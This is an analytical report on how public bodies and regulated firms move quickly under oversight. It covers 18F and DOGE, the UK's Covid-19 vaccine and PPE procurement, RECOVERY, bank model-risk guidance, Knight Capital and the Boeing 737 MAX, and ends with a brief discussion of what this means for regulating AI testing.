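The American teams were created after HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under President Barack Obama's health reform, failed at its launch in 2013. Contracts for the site had come to about $500 million. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, attributed the failure to mistakes in contract planning and weak oversight. Mergel cites figures showing that 94% of high-risk federal IT projects ran late and over budget and that 40% were never finished, while about three-quarters of the IT budget went on running old systems.

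In 2014 the US government created two digital service teams. The US Digital Service, in the White House, sent small groups to urgent problems, such as paper immigration forms and veterans' health services. 18F, in the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, worked more like an in-house consultancy. Its engineers sat beside an agency's own staff and taught them to work in short cycles. The chief information officer of the Federal Election Commission called this a "game-changer" in a testimonial on 18F's website, which former staff now run and which is unlikely to include complaints.

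Direct File, a free service for filing tax returns online, provides better evidence. 18F, the US Digital Service and outside contractors helped the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) build it. More than 140,000 taxpayers in 12 states used it in its pilot year, according to 18F's *Interrupted projects*. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* attributes the project's success to having one accountable owner who could make daily decisions, and to putting customer support and product staff together. Yet it also concludes that Direct File "didn't change the IRS".

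That judgement comes from a series of retrospectives with more than 100 people, including current and former staff of both teams. Participants in every session complained that the work had lacked a long-term strategy. Teams counted their own presence in an agency as success, and with no agreed standard for a good service, they were "effectively grading their own homework". They also relied on exceptions to the hiring rules, which relieved the pressure on Congress to fix those rules. People who attend such sessions tend to care about the cause, so their criticism of their own work deserves some weight, but they are less reliable on how much good the teams did.

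Outside auditors checked 18F at least once, in 2017, when the General Services Administration's inspector general found that it had not properly followed the agency's IT security rules. Aaron Snow, a co-founder who had run the unit, did not deny this but argued that the rules had added cost and delay without making anything safer, and that "checking compliance boxes is often conflated with actual security". He may have been right about those rules, but outsiders can verify compliance much more easily than a team's own belief that its systems are safe. If each fast-moving team can decide which safeguards are pointless, the public has to rely on that team's judgment.

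### How the US Digital Service became DOGE

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. DOGE stands for Department of Government Efficiency, though Congress never created such a department. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had championed the idea and became its public face. Renaming an existing office immediately gave DOGE a place in the White House, staff and a budget without legislation.

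The order's stated purpose was still to modernise federal technology. It also created a temporary organisation, due to end on 4 July 2026, and required every agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four people within 30 days. Agencies had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as far as the law allowed. In February another order required agencies to consult their DOGE team leader on hiring and barred them from filling a vacancy against the leader's advice unless the agency head overruled the leader.

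DOGE had no formal power to cancel a contract or dismiss another agency's staff. Agency heads signed those decisions, but they were dealing with people who had the president's backing, and it was often unclear who had really decided. A White House official told a court in February 2025 that Musk was an adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions. In March a federal judge, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk had probably directed the closure of the US foreign aid agency's headquarters without the appointment that the Constitution requires for such power. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later.

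18F's former staff say DOGE dismantled it on 1 March 2025, and they have appealed to the board that hears dismissed civil servants' cases. The interrupted projects they list include a new National Weather Service website, which had a pilot version running and was still expanding. Agencies had chosen to hire 18F, but they could not refuse the role the government gave its other digital team. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) draws lessons for future teams from the unit's record.

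### Treasury and Social Security data

DOGE's access to personal data produced the most important court cases. The Treasury's payment systems handle more than $5 trillion a year and hold the bank details of people who receive tax refunds, benefits and salaries. Treasury officials gave a DOGE engineer access, and later told a court that they had mistakenly and briefly given him the ability to change records in one system as well as read them. In February 2025 a New York judge, Jeannette Vargas, blocked DOGE's access because the Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily in granting it so hastily. In April she allowed one DOGE employee access after the Treasury had trained and vetted him.

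In March, however, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington declined to block access to the same Treasury systems because the groups suing had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Both judges were ruling on emergency requests, which usually require a strong legal case and harm that a later judgment could not repair. Such harm is difficult to show when a data breach has not yet happened.

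The Social Security Administration keeps the earnings, medical and family records of almost everyone in the country. In March and April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland barred DOGE's team there from records that identified individuals. She found that the government had not explained why people looking for fraud needed all of them, and called the search a "fishing expedition". The administration could still give the team anonymised data, and individual records where it could show a need. The appeals court left her order in place, but on 6 June the Supreme Court suspended it in an unsigned order, with three justices dissenting, letting the team use the records while the case continued. In August an appeals court also threw out a separate order that had kept DOGE from data at the Treasury and two other agencies.

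The courts thus gave DOGE several important victories, mostly on whether access could go ahead during the lawsuits, but they did not find that the data were safe. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper security. The agency replied that it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, disclosing that members of the DOGE team had shared data through an outside server that Social Security had not approved, and that the agency could not tell exactly what they had put there. Hollander, the appeals court and then the Supreme Court had all ruled without knowing this.

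### Savings and the end of DOGE

Musk first spoke of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending, but by October 2025 DOGE claimed $214 billion in savings on its website. Journalists did much of the early public checking of DOGE's claims. Politico examined $32.7 billion of the savings claimed from cancelled contracts and found that about $1.4 billion, or 4%, was real. The New York Times reviewed the 40 largest items on DOGE's list and found only 12 that appeared accurate.

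Much of the gap came from how DOGE counted savings. A federal contract often has a ceiling, the most that an agency may order under it. If the ceiling is $100 million, and the agency has ordered $20 million of work and expects to order $10 million more, cancelling saves at most $10 million, less any closing costs. DOGE's method could record $80 million. The agency can still spend even the $10 million on something else unless Congress takes it back, as it did with about $9 billion of other approved spending in July 2025.

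Federal spending nevertheless rose in the 2025 financial year, but pensions, health care and interest drive the total and DOGE had little influence on them, so total spending is a poor test of its work. Its effect on staffing is much clearer. Around 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, many under resignation offers that DOGE had promoted. The government saves their salaries, though it may have to pay contractors or new recruits to do some of the work.

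Musk left at the end of May 2025. In November Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, eight months before the temporary organisation was due to expire. Some of its staff had taken other government jobs. The executive order set no end date for the renamed US DOGE Service, so closing the temporary organisation would not bring back the old US Digital Service.

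### The case for an outside force

DOGE's defenders argue that agencies had ignored politer reformers for years. The evidence on the earlier teams partly supports them. Mergel's figures on failed projects date from after the US Digital Service had started work, and the Federation of American Scientists found that good projects seldom changed the agencies around them. The Government Accountability Office estimates that federal agencies make well over $100 billion in improper payments each year, including payments to the wrong person or without proper documents. An agency that can refuse access to its data can also hide how badly it runs. On this view, an elected president is entitled to have career officials carry out the programme, and their slow procedures are themselves a failure of accountability.

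This is a good argument for strong powers to inspect agencies, but a weaker one for the methods DOGE used. Inspectors general already had broad legal access to their agencies' records, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week. If the aim was to find improper payments, DOGE could have worked with inspectors general on a sample of records and published its method. Its counting errors suggest this would have been worthwhile, since in its hurry DOGE released figures before anyone had checked what a contract ceiling was.

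### What differed between the two periods

GDS also had considerable power over other agencies, so that power alone does not explain what went wrong with DOGE. GDS's veto was narrow, covering mostly new spending on technology. When it refused a project, the existing service kept running and the department could submit a better proposal. Orders in 2025 gave DOGE teams a role in hiring and in reviewing contracts and grants across whole agencies, well beyond technology. DOGE's official purpose was still modernisation, which made it hard for a court or Congress to judge whether it was staying within its mandate.

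The earlier American teams usually needed an agency's consent. An agency that distrusted 18F could choose not to hire it, and the US Digital Service worked on projects that departments had requested or the president had made a priority. This limited how much the teams could change, as their alumni complain. It also meant that someone who understood the service being changed had agreed to let them in and could warn them what might break. DOGE's teams had the president's authority whether or not the host agency agreed, so career staff who objected had little bargaining power. David Lebryk, the senior Treasury official who oversaw the payment systems, left after a dispute over access to them.

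Vargas's rulings on the Treasury show how much delay adequate data safeguards might have caused. The employee she admitted in April first had to be trained and vetted, which the Treasury did within weeks. Had it done the same in January, DOGE would have started perhaps a month later and might have avoided a lawsuit that kept it out for longer. The earlier teams also fell short on safeguards, as 18F's inspector general found, but that investigation was published and the person who had been in charge answered it publicly.

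It was often hard to tell who was in charge of DOGE. The White House named Amy Gleason as acting administrator more than a month after the order that created it, while Musk spoke in public as though he were running it. The government also argued that DOGE was exempt from the law that lets the public request agency records. In March 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper found that it probably was not exempt, because it appeared to exercise real power of its own. In June, the Supreme Court restricted the questions that a watchdog group could ask to prove that DOGE had such power. A digital service team that only advises can reasonably claim some privacy for its advice, but one that decides which jobs to fill and which contracts to end needs a named head whom Congress can question.

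The periods differ most in how easily the government could undo its actions. The US Digital Service could withdraw a bad web page the same afternoon, and GDS could abandon Verify at a cost of £154 million. The government can rehire some dismissed experts, as several agencies did in 2025, but others will have found new jobs, and a clinic that closed when its grant ended may not reopen. Copied personal data are even harder to recover, because an agency that doesn't know what is on an outside server cannot be sure of getting it back.

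## How did pandemic bodies save years, and which shortcuts failed?

Covid-19 is the best-documented test of public bodies working at emergency speed. Delay meant more deaths each day, and auditors, courts and a public inquiry have since examined the records. A new vaccine normally takes at least ten years to reach the public. The UK gave its first Covid-19 vaccine dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020, nine months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But the UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gowns, and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

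### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce inside the business department in April 2020 because it doubted that civil servants knew enough to secure a vaccine quickly. In May Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chose Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, to chair it. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham lists her conditions: a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and advance approval of all communications. She seldom used the direct line, but most weekends she spoke to the business secretary, who answered to Parliament for the Taskforce and its money.

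Bingham recruited experts from industry, while Nick Elliott, the director general, built the Whitehall side and made sure decisions were lawful. By December about 80 of the Taskforce's 202 full-time-equivalent staff came from outside the civil service. Before Bingham arrived, officials had asked a management consultancy to survey the possible vaccines. She gave the work to her own team instead because the firm had no specialist knowledge of vaccines.

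The Taskforce then had to choose among about 190 candidates. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), officials first dropped any vaccine that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and the company's ability to deliver, and started detailed checks on 12. The Taskforce eventually made deals for seven.

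The UK's Vaccine Taskforce bought several vaccines because each was likely to fail. *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) reports that the original business case gave each vaccine a 5% to 10% chance of success. If seven vaccines each had a 10% chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was 52%. At 5% each, it was 30%. Vaccines of the same type may well fail together, so the Taskforce spread its purchases over four types. All seven eventually won UK approval, the last in December 2022. Under the same assumptions, the chance of that was at most one in ten million, so the original estimates were almost certainly too pessimistic. Officials could not have known this in June 2020, when nobody had ever made a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus.

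The government also paid before it knew the trial results. By 8 December 2020 it had signed five contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator approved any vaccine. The money let companies start manufacturing during the trials. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed, and two others provided for a partial refund. The government also agreed to cover some of the companies' legal liabilities, with no upper limit in four of the five contracts.

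Finally, the Taskforce got quicker decisions on spending. The business department's committee for large investments reviewed the Taskforce's proposals in seven to nine days instead of four weeks. The Treasury let the department spend up to £150 million on one investment without Treasury approval, up from £70 million. Above that limit, a single panel of four ministers considered each proposal. Officials still had to write a full business case, and the department's accounting officer, who answers personally for its spending, had to assess it.

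The faster committee saved about three weeks per proposal, which mattered when other countries were bidding for the same doses. But most of the years saved came from making vaccines while the trials were still running, and from earlier research on related viruses. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, which end only when enough participants have caught the disease.

### What the auditors questioned

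The National Audit Office examined the programme while it was under way. One of its concerns was that officials had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made it harder to see why they had chosen one over another. The officials replied that ministers were deciding as information arrived and could not compare different types side by side. That reasonably explains why they did not rank the vaccines, but writing a short score for each would probably have taken little time.

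Thirty-eight people in the Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest. A registered conflict is not evidence of a bad decision, and a team of industry experts with no interests to declare would probably have been wrong for the job. Bingham left several boards, and an investment trust that her firm managed stopped trading vaccine shares during her term and for a year afterwards, even though this risked losses for its investors. But the prime minister, who had known her at university, chose her without open competition.

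In February 2021 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, praised the speed of the vaccine purchases but concluded that the department could have been more transparent about its decisions. In the UK government's *COVID-19* response, officials defended Bingham's appointment as an unpaid, six-month post made directly by ministers, and said the government uses the standard process where it can. The committee had a point, since an open process can be short. Had the vaccines failed, the public might have judged her appointment much as it later judged the PPE contracts.

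Accountability for results was also late. The official responsible for the Taskforce's performance started in June 2020, but the department did not settle the details of the role until November, after it had signed all five contracts. Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained in June that the Taskforce's senior boards lacked people who knew how to deliver vaccines to the public. Regular senior representation came only in September. This was a risk because the first approved vaccine needed storage below minus 60°C, came in packs of 975 doses and lasted five days once thawed.

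The UK Health Security Agency estimated that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). The Taskforce deserves credit for only part of this, since the UK would have bought vaccines without it. The best comparison is with the European Union, which reached its deal with Pfizer and BioNTech in November 2020, almost four months after the UK. But the UK reached its deal for the Oxford University and AstraZeneca vaccine on 17 May 2020, 11 days after Bingham accepted her post, so others had probably done much of the work. The Taskforce was also slower than the United States to buy Moderna's vaccine and at first secured only seven million doses.

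### Rolling review

The Taskforce bought vaccines, but the decision to approve them belonged to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had no money at stake in the contracts. Normally a company finishes its studies and submits all its evidence at once. In a rolling review, the company submits each part of the evidence as soon as that part is ready, and the regulator starts work on it immediately.

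Suppose laboratory results arrive in month one, manufacturing data in month three and trial results in month six, and one team needs two months to assess each. If the team starts on each part as it arrives, it finishes in month eight instead of month 12, when it would finish if it waited for the complete file. Either way, it spends six months assessing the same evidence.

The MHRA began a rolling review of data on the Pfizer vaccine in October 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their final results on 18 November, from a trial with about 43,000 participants. Of the 170 who had fallen ill with Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which gave an efficacy of 95%. The MHRA authorised the vaccine for temporary supply two weeks later, on 2 December. The European Medicines Agency, which also used rolling review, took until 21 December and recommended a fuller form of approval.

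Rolling review can waste effort, because staff may spend months on a vaccine that then fails its trial. Long contact with a company might also make a regulator reluctant to reject its vaccine. The MHRA kept its standard of evidence for efficacy, but it could not speed up the discovery of rare side effects. By the end of March 2021 it had received 79 reports of an unusual clotting disorder after about 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, or roughly four per million. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 12,000 people would find 0.05 cases on average. The UK found the problem by monitoring people after vaccination, and in April its advisers recommended a different vaccine for healthy adults under 30.

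### RECOVERY and hydroxychloroquine

Doctors treating Covid-19 in early 2020 had no proven drug. Two Oxford researchers, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, designed the RECOVERY trial to test several existing medicines at once in ordinary hospitals. They drafted the protocol on 10 March and enrolled the first patient nine days later. By mid-June the trial had enrolled more than 11,500 patients in about 175 hospitals.

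The trial was fast partly because it gave busy staff little extra work. A doctor entered a few details online, and a computer assigned the patient at random to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the drugs. Staff filled in one more form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and the researchers took other information from health service records. Patients and doctors knew which drug the patient was getting, which can distort judgements about symptoms but would hardly affect the main outcome, death within 28 days. An independent committee monitored the results, and the researchers could drop or add a drug without starting a new trial.

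On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It had given the drug to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 on usual care:

| Patients at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
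| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors would have struggled to find this pattern from experience, and the World Health Organization had been advising against routine use of steroids. The National Health Service began using the drug the day the trial results were announced, and later estimated that it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

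On 28 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Donald Trump had promoted. Doctors could give stockpiled supplies to hospital patients who could not join a trial. The law required only that the drug "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA relied on laboratory studies and a few reports from patients. It warned of dangerous heart rhythms in April and revoked the authorisation on 15 June.

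The RECOVERY trial began testing hydroxychloroquine on 25 March and stopped on 5 June because the drug did not work. In the final results, 27.0% of patients given it died, against 25.0% on usual care. The trial took slightly less time than the FDA took to authorise the drug and then revoke the authorisation. The UK's chief medical officers wrote to hospitals on 1 April, urging doctors to enrol patients in trials and strongly discouraging unproven treatments outside them.

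In the FDA's defence, people were dying, the drug had a long safety record in other diseases, and the agency reversed its decision after 79 days. That is a fairly good result by Collingridge's test of whether people can discover and correct a mistake easily. But the evidence for the reversal came from trials, including RECOVERY, rather than from the authorisation itself, and each patient treated outside a trial was one fewer who could help settle the question.

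### The VIP lane

PPE buyers instead had too many offers, because more than 15,000 suppliers responded to a government appeal to businesses for help. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, explains in *Module 5 Report* (2026) that ministers, MPs and senior officials forwarded offers from people who had contacted them, then chased the buyers for news. In March 2020 a senior health service official had the most promising of these offers sent to a separate mailbox, which became the High Priority Lane, also known as the VIP lane.

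Staff screened these offers against less demanding criteria and tried to contact each supplier within 24 hours. Suppliers also had their own caseworkers, who told them what was missing from their offers. After the first screening, referred offers went through the same technical and financial checks as the others. But the head start mattered because officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks, so a supplier in the ordinary queue could fail just by waiting.

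The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that 47 of 493 suppliers in the UK's high-priority lane for PPE had won contracts (about one in ten), compared with 104 of 14,892 outside it (fewer than one in a hundred). Hallett's later count was 54 of 430 in the lane (13%) and 160 of 15,194 outside it (1%).

These rates don't prove favouritism, since large, serious firms may have been more likely to approach a minister. Officials who ran the lane told Hallett that its offers were bigger and better, but the results give that claim little support. Of the health department's 374 PPE contracts, 117 came through the lane, and 21 of those (18%) had a confirmed quality problem, compared with 19 of the other 257 (7%). Only 11% of the lane's contracts were with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the rest, and its average prices were higher. Some of that price gap may be because the lane bought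 earlier, when the market was at its worst, and some data are missing. Still, if referral had been a good sign of quality, the lane's contracts should have turned out better than the others.

Nearly two-thirds of the people who referred successful suppliers had apparently not checked them. Fifteen of the 36 had a connection to the governing Conservative Party, although opposition politicians referred suppliers too. Hallett found no corruption in the final contract awards, but found the system "inherently biased" towards people with connections to the government.

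In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because officials had given some offers priority without an objective reason, which breached the duty to treat bidders equally. The judge refused to make a formal declaration against the government because the two companies at issue would very probably have won their contracts anyway. The ruling came nearly two years after the awards and left the contracts in place.

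The VIP lane probably didn't save time overall, because it moved some suppliers forward by moving others back and took more experienced staff away from the ordinary queue. An official update in April 2020 recorded that VIP cases were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities". The waste came mainly from a lack of reliable figures on how much PPE hospitals held and used, rather than from the lane. Without those figures, buyers could not tell when they had enough. The Taskforce also bought far more than the country needed, but it did so deliberately, in case most vaccines failed.

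Secrecy made matters worse. The law required the health department to publish basic details of each contract within 30 days, including those awarded without competition, but it missed the deadline for 504 of 535 PPE contracts awarded by early October 2020. Hallett considers the early delays understandable but notes that the lack of information led to suspicion.

The government took a better approach in the same months with UK Make, a programme to manufacture PPE at home. It looked for companies that could produce at scale instead of sorting through whatever offers arrived. One team then took each manufacturer through all eight steps of approval, and the first aprons arrived 25 days after the team formed. Hallett found performance problems in 29% of UK Make's contracts, compared with 56% of those that a parallel programme made in China. She also concluded that UK Make could have started up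 to six weeks earlier if the government had acted sooner on its own plans.

### How each case saved time

Between them, the pandemic bodies removed waiting, overlapped steps, prepared in advance and omitted checks.

| Case | Where the time came from | What happened to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce spending approvals | Less waiting between committees | Kept the business case and the accounting officer's assessment |
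| Early vaccine contracts | Overlapping manufacture with trials | Kept independent approval, but put £914 million at risk |
| Rolling review | Overlapping assessment with trials | Kept the evidence required |
| RECOVERY | One protocol for many drugs, and less paperwork | Kept randomisation and independent monitoring |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Omitting a trial before authorisation | Relied on monitoring and revocation |
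| VIP lane | A better place in the queue for some | Weakened the first screening and equal treatment |

The successful cases mostly finished sooner by using more money or staff time. That is expensive, and a finance ministry will not always agree to it. In a paper that the inquiry released in 2025, the Vaccine Taskforce warned that its pace would be "difficult to replicate in peacetime" and proposed a permanent agency to maintain its networks. Instead, the government moved vaccine purchasing to the UK Health Security Agency when the Taskforce closed in 2022. Dunton (2026) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett's inquiry has since recommended a standing pool of officials trained in emergency purchasing.

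### Would the same methods work for AI?

The UK government modelled its 2023 AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, and some pandemic methods transfer to AI. An agency can hire outside experts and publish their interests. It can pay for testing equipment before it knows which model will need it. It can also copy the RECOVERY trial by writing one test protocol in advance and running every new model through it.

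The hardest thing to copy for AI is the endpoint, the outcome a trial measures. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, and nobody disputed that fewer was better. AI testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory task, but there is no agreement on what score should stop a release, or on how well the score predicts harm outside the test. Without such agreement, a fast review may produce only a dispute over whether to release the model. Some of the harms that worry testers most may also be very rare, like the clotting disorder, but too large to leave to monitoring after release.

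AI models also keep changing after they are tested, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines given to the public were the same ones used in the trials. This difference is smaller than it looks, because vaccines were later updated too. In August 2022 the MHRA approved an updated Covid-19 vaccine largely on the antibodies it produced, without another trial of tens of thousands of people. It could do this because earlier research had linked antibodies to protection. AI testers would need a similar link between test scores and real incidents before they could safely approve an updated model on a short test. An agency could start building that link now by recording what models do after release and comparing it with what the tests predicted, though the work would be slow.

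Vaccine makers handed over their data early because they could not sell without approval. If an AI developer can release a model without approval, its participation in a rolling review is voluntary, and it can withdraw when the results become inconvenient. A regulator would need a legal right to see test results during development, or the power to delay a release until it had seen them.

Speed also served the companies' interests in the pandemic, since a quick decision usually meant a quick sale. An AI regulator may need to move quickly to restrict a product against its maker's wishes. The hydroxychloroquine case suggests a way to handle thin evidence, whether the regulator is allowing a product or restricting it. Each emergency decision could come with a study to show whether it was right and a deadline for acting on the result.

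## How do regulated firms move fast under independent checks?

Pandemic bodies worked quickly and carefully for months, usually with extra money. Banks, stockbrokers and aircraft makers have to do so for decades while competing with one another and answering to a regulator. They generally separate the people who build a product or take a risk from the people who judge whether it is safe. The first group then has to wait for the second, and managers under commercial pressure find ways to shorten the wait. Investigators have documented several of the resulting failures in detail, and their findings are better evidence than firms' accounts of their own successes.

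### Builders, checkers and auditors in banks

Many banks call this separation the "three lines of defence". Business units, such as lending and trading desks, are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge the business units. Internal auditors test whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors.

Banks have worked this out most fully for models. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank can lose money if the estimate is wrong or if staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It divides the work among model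 owners, risk-control staff and internal audit, much like the "three lines of defence", though it does not use that phrase.

Under this guidance a bank keeps an inventory of the models it is using, developing or has recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it, when staff last validated it and any exceptions to policy. The inventory takes effort to maintain, but if a data supplier reports an error, the bank can quickly look up the affected models instead of asking every department.

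Validation means checking that a model works as intended. People who did not build the model, and who have no stake in whether it passes, examine its theory and data and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators called the aim "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. They did not want banks to rely on a model's users to check it, because a trader is unlikely to question a model that makes their results look good. They said control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and banks should reject models with faults too severe to fix.

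Fully validating every model would be slow, so the regulators let banks match the effort to materiality, meaning how much harm a faulty model could do. If a bank has 600 models and a full validation takes eight staff-weeks, validating them all would take 4,800 staff-weeks. Fully validating 60 and giving the other 540 a one-week check would take 1,020. The saving depends on classifying models honestly, and a business unit in a hurry has a reason to call its model minor. Control staff could also let a unit use a model before validation was complete, provided they limited its use and set a deadline for finishing the work.

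These arrangements did not stop JPMorgan Chase from losing more than $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades. In January 2012 the bank's chief investment office was exceeding its risk limit while it developed a new model for measuring that risk. Its staff pressed the bank's model reviewers, who worked outside the office, to hurry. The reviewers kept to the office's timetable and approved the new model, which roughly halved the measured risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that employees ran the model through spreadsheets they updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

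### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the model inventory, the tailoring to materiality and effective challenge, but it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also said that supervisors would not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

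The agencies also dropped the call for a review of each model at least once a year and the explicit statement that control staff should have authority to restrict models. Validators still need enough independence to stay objective, but the agencies now judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. JPMorgan's experience gives some support for this, because its separate reviewers still approved a bad model. The drawback is that examiners can check reporting lines quickly but may spend months arguing with a bank over whether its review was rigorous.

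The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy. The agencies explained that these systems are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applications but not an AI agent that moves customers' money. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit large language models but took a risk by not replacing it. By June, examiners were still raising AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank could therefore be asked about its AI without knowing what examiners would consider a good answer.

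The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, 201 days after the exclusion, with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new name for AI, taken from an executive order. The OCC suggests that banks strengthen controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can initiate payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may choose to have a person approve each action beforehand or monitor the system with a practical ability to intervene.

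The law firm also stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. An agency can instruct its own examiners much faster than it can make a rule for banks, which helps explain how the OCC could issue the framework within months and can promise regular updates. But without enforceable requirements, a bank can ignore the framework without breaking a rule.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

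A bank can rely on a faulty model for months before anyone notices, but the failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, took 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed it in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight stopped using a piece of trading code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 staff moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In 2012 programmers prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August, and reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new software a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

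When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, which left it with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and unintended short positions of $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Many accounts repeat Knight's early estimate of $440 million.

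Knight's staged release gave little protection, because the exchange programme had not opened and the early stages carried none of the orders that would have exposed the mistake. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but going over it did not stop the trading, because the limit relied on a person watching the screen and knowing what it was. Staff then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

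The SEC found that Knight lacked automatic limits linked to its orders, a comparison between orders entering and leaving the router, and instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. It concluded that a second technician could have prevented the event. The firm did have compliance reviews, but staff only listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Each review also needed approval from a senior member of the business unit under review. After a separate error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

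The SEC already had a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. It took more than 14 months to issue its order, but a faster investigation could not have saved the money. When a system can do damage in minutes, the regulator has to rely on automatic limits that the firm installs beforehand, and has to test that they work.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let private engineers do part of its work because it cannot employ enough specialists to examine every component. It once appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. Under a 2009 arrangement, Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted for the agency. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees. Lockheed's Skunk Works had also tested its own aircraft, but it did so in daily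 contact with its customer.

The arrangement came under strain with the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded the next year by fitting new engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the industry had become safe largely by building in redundancy.

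A US House transportation committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although some Boeing employees acting for the agency knew of it. Boeing later gave MCAS more power, and in 2016 FAA officials who did not know about the change agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

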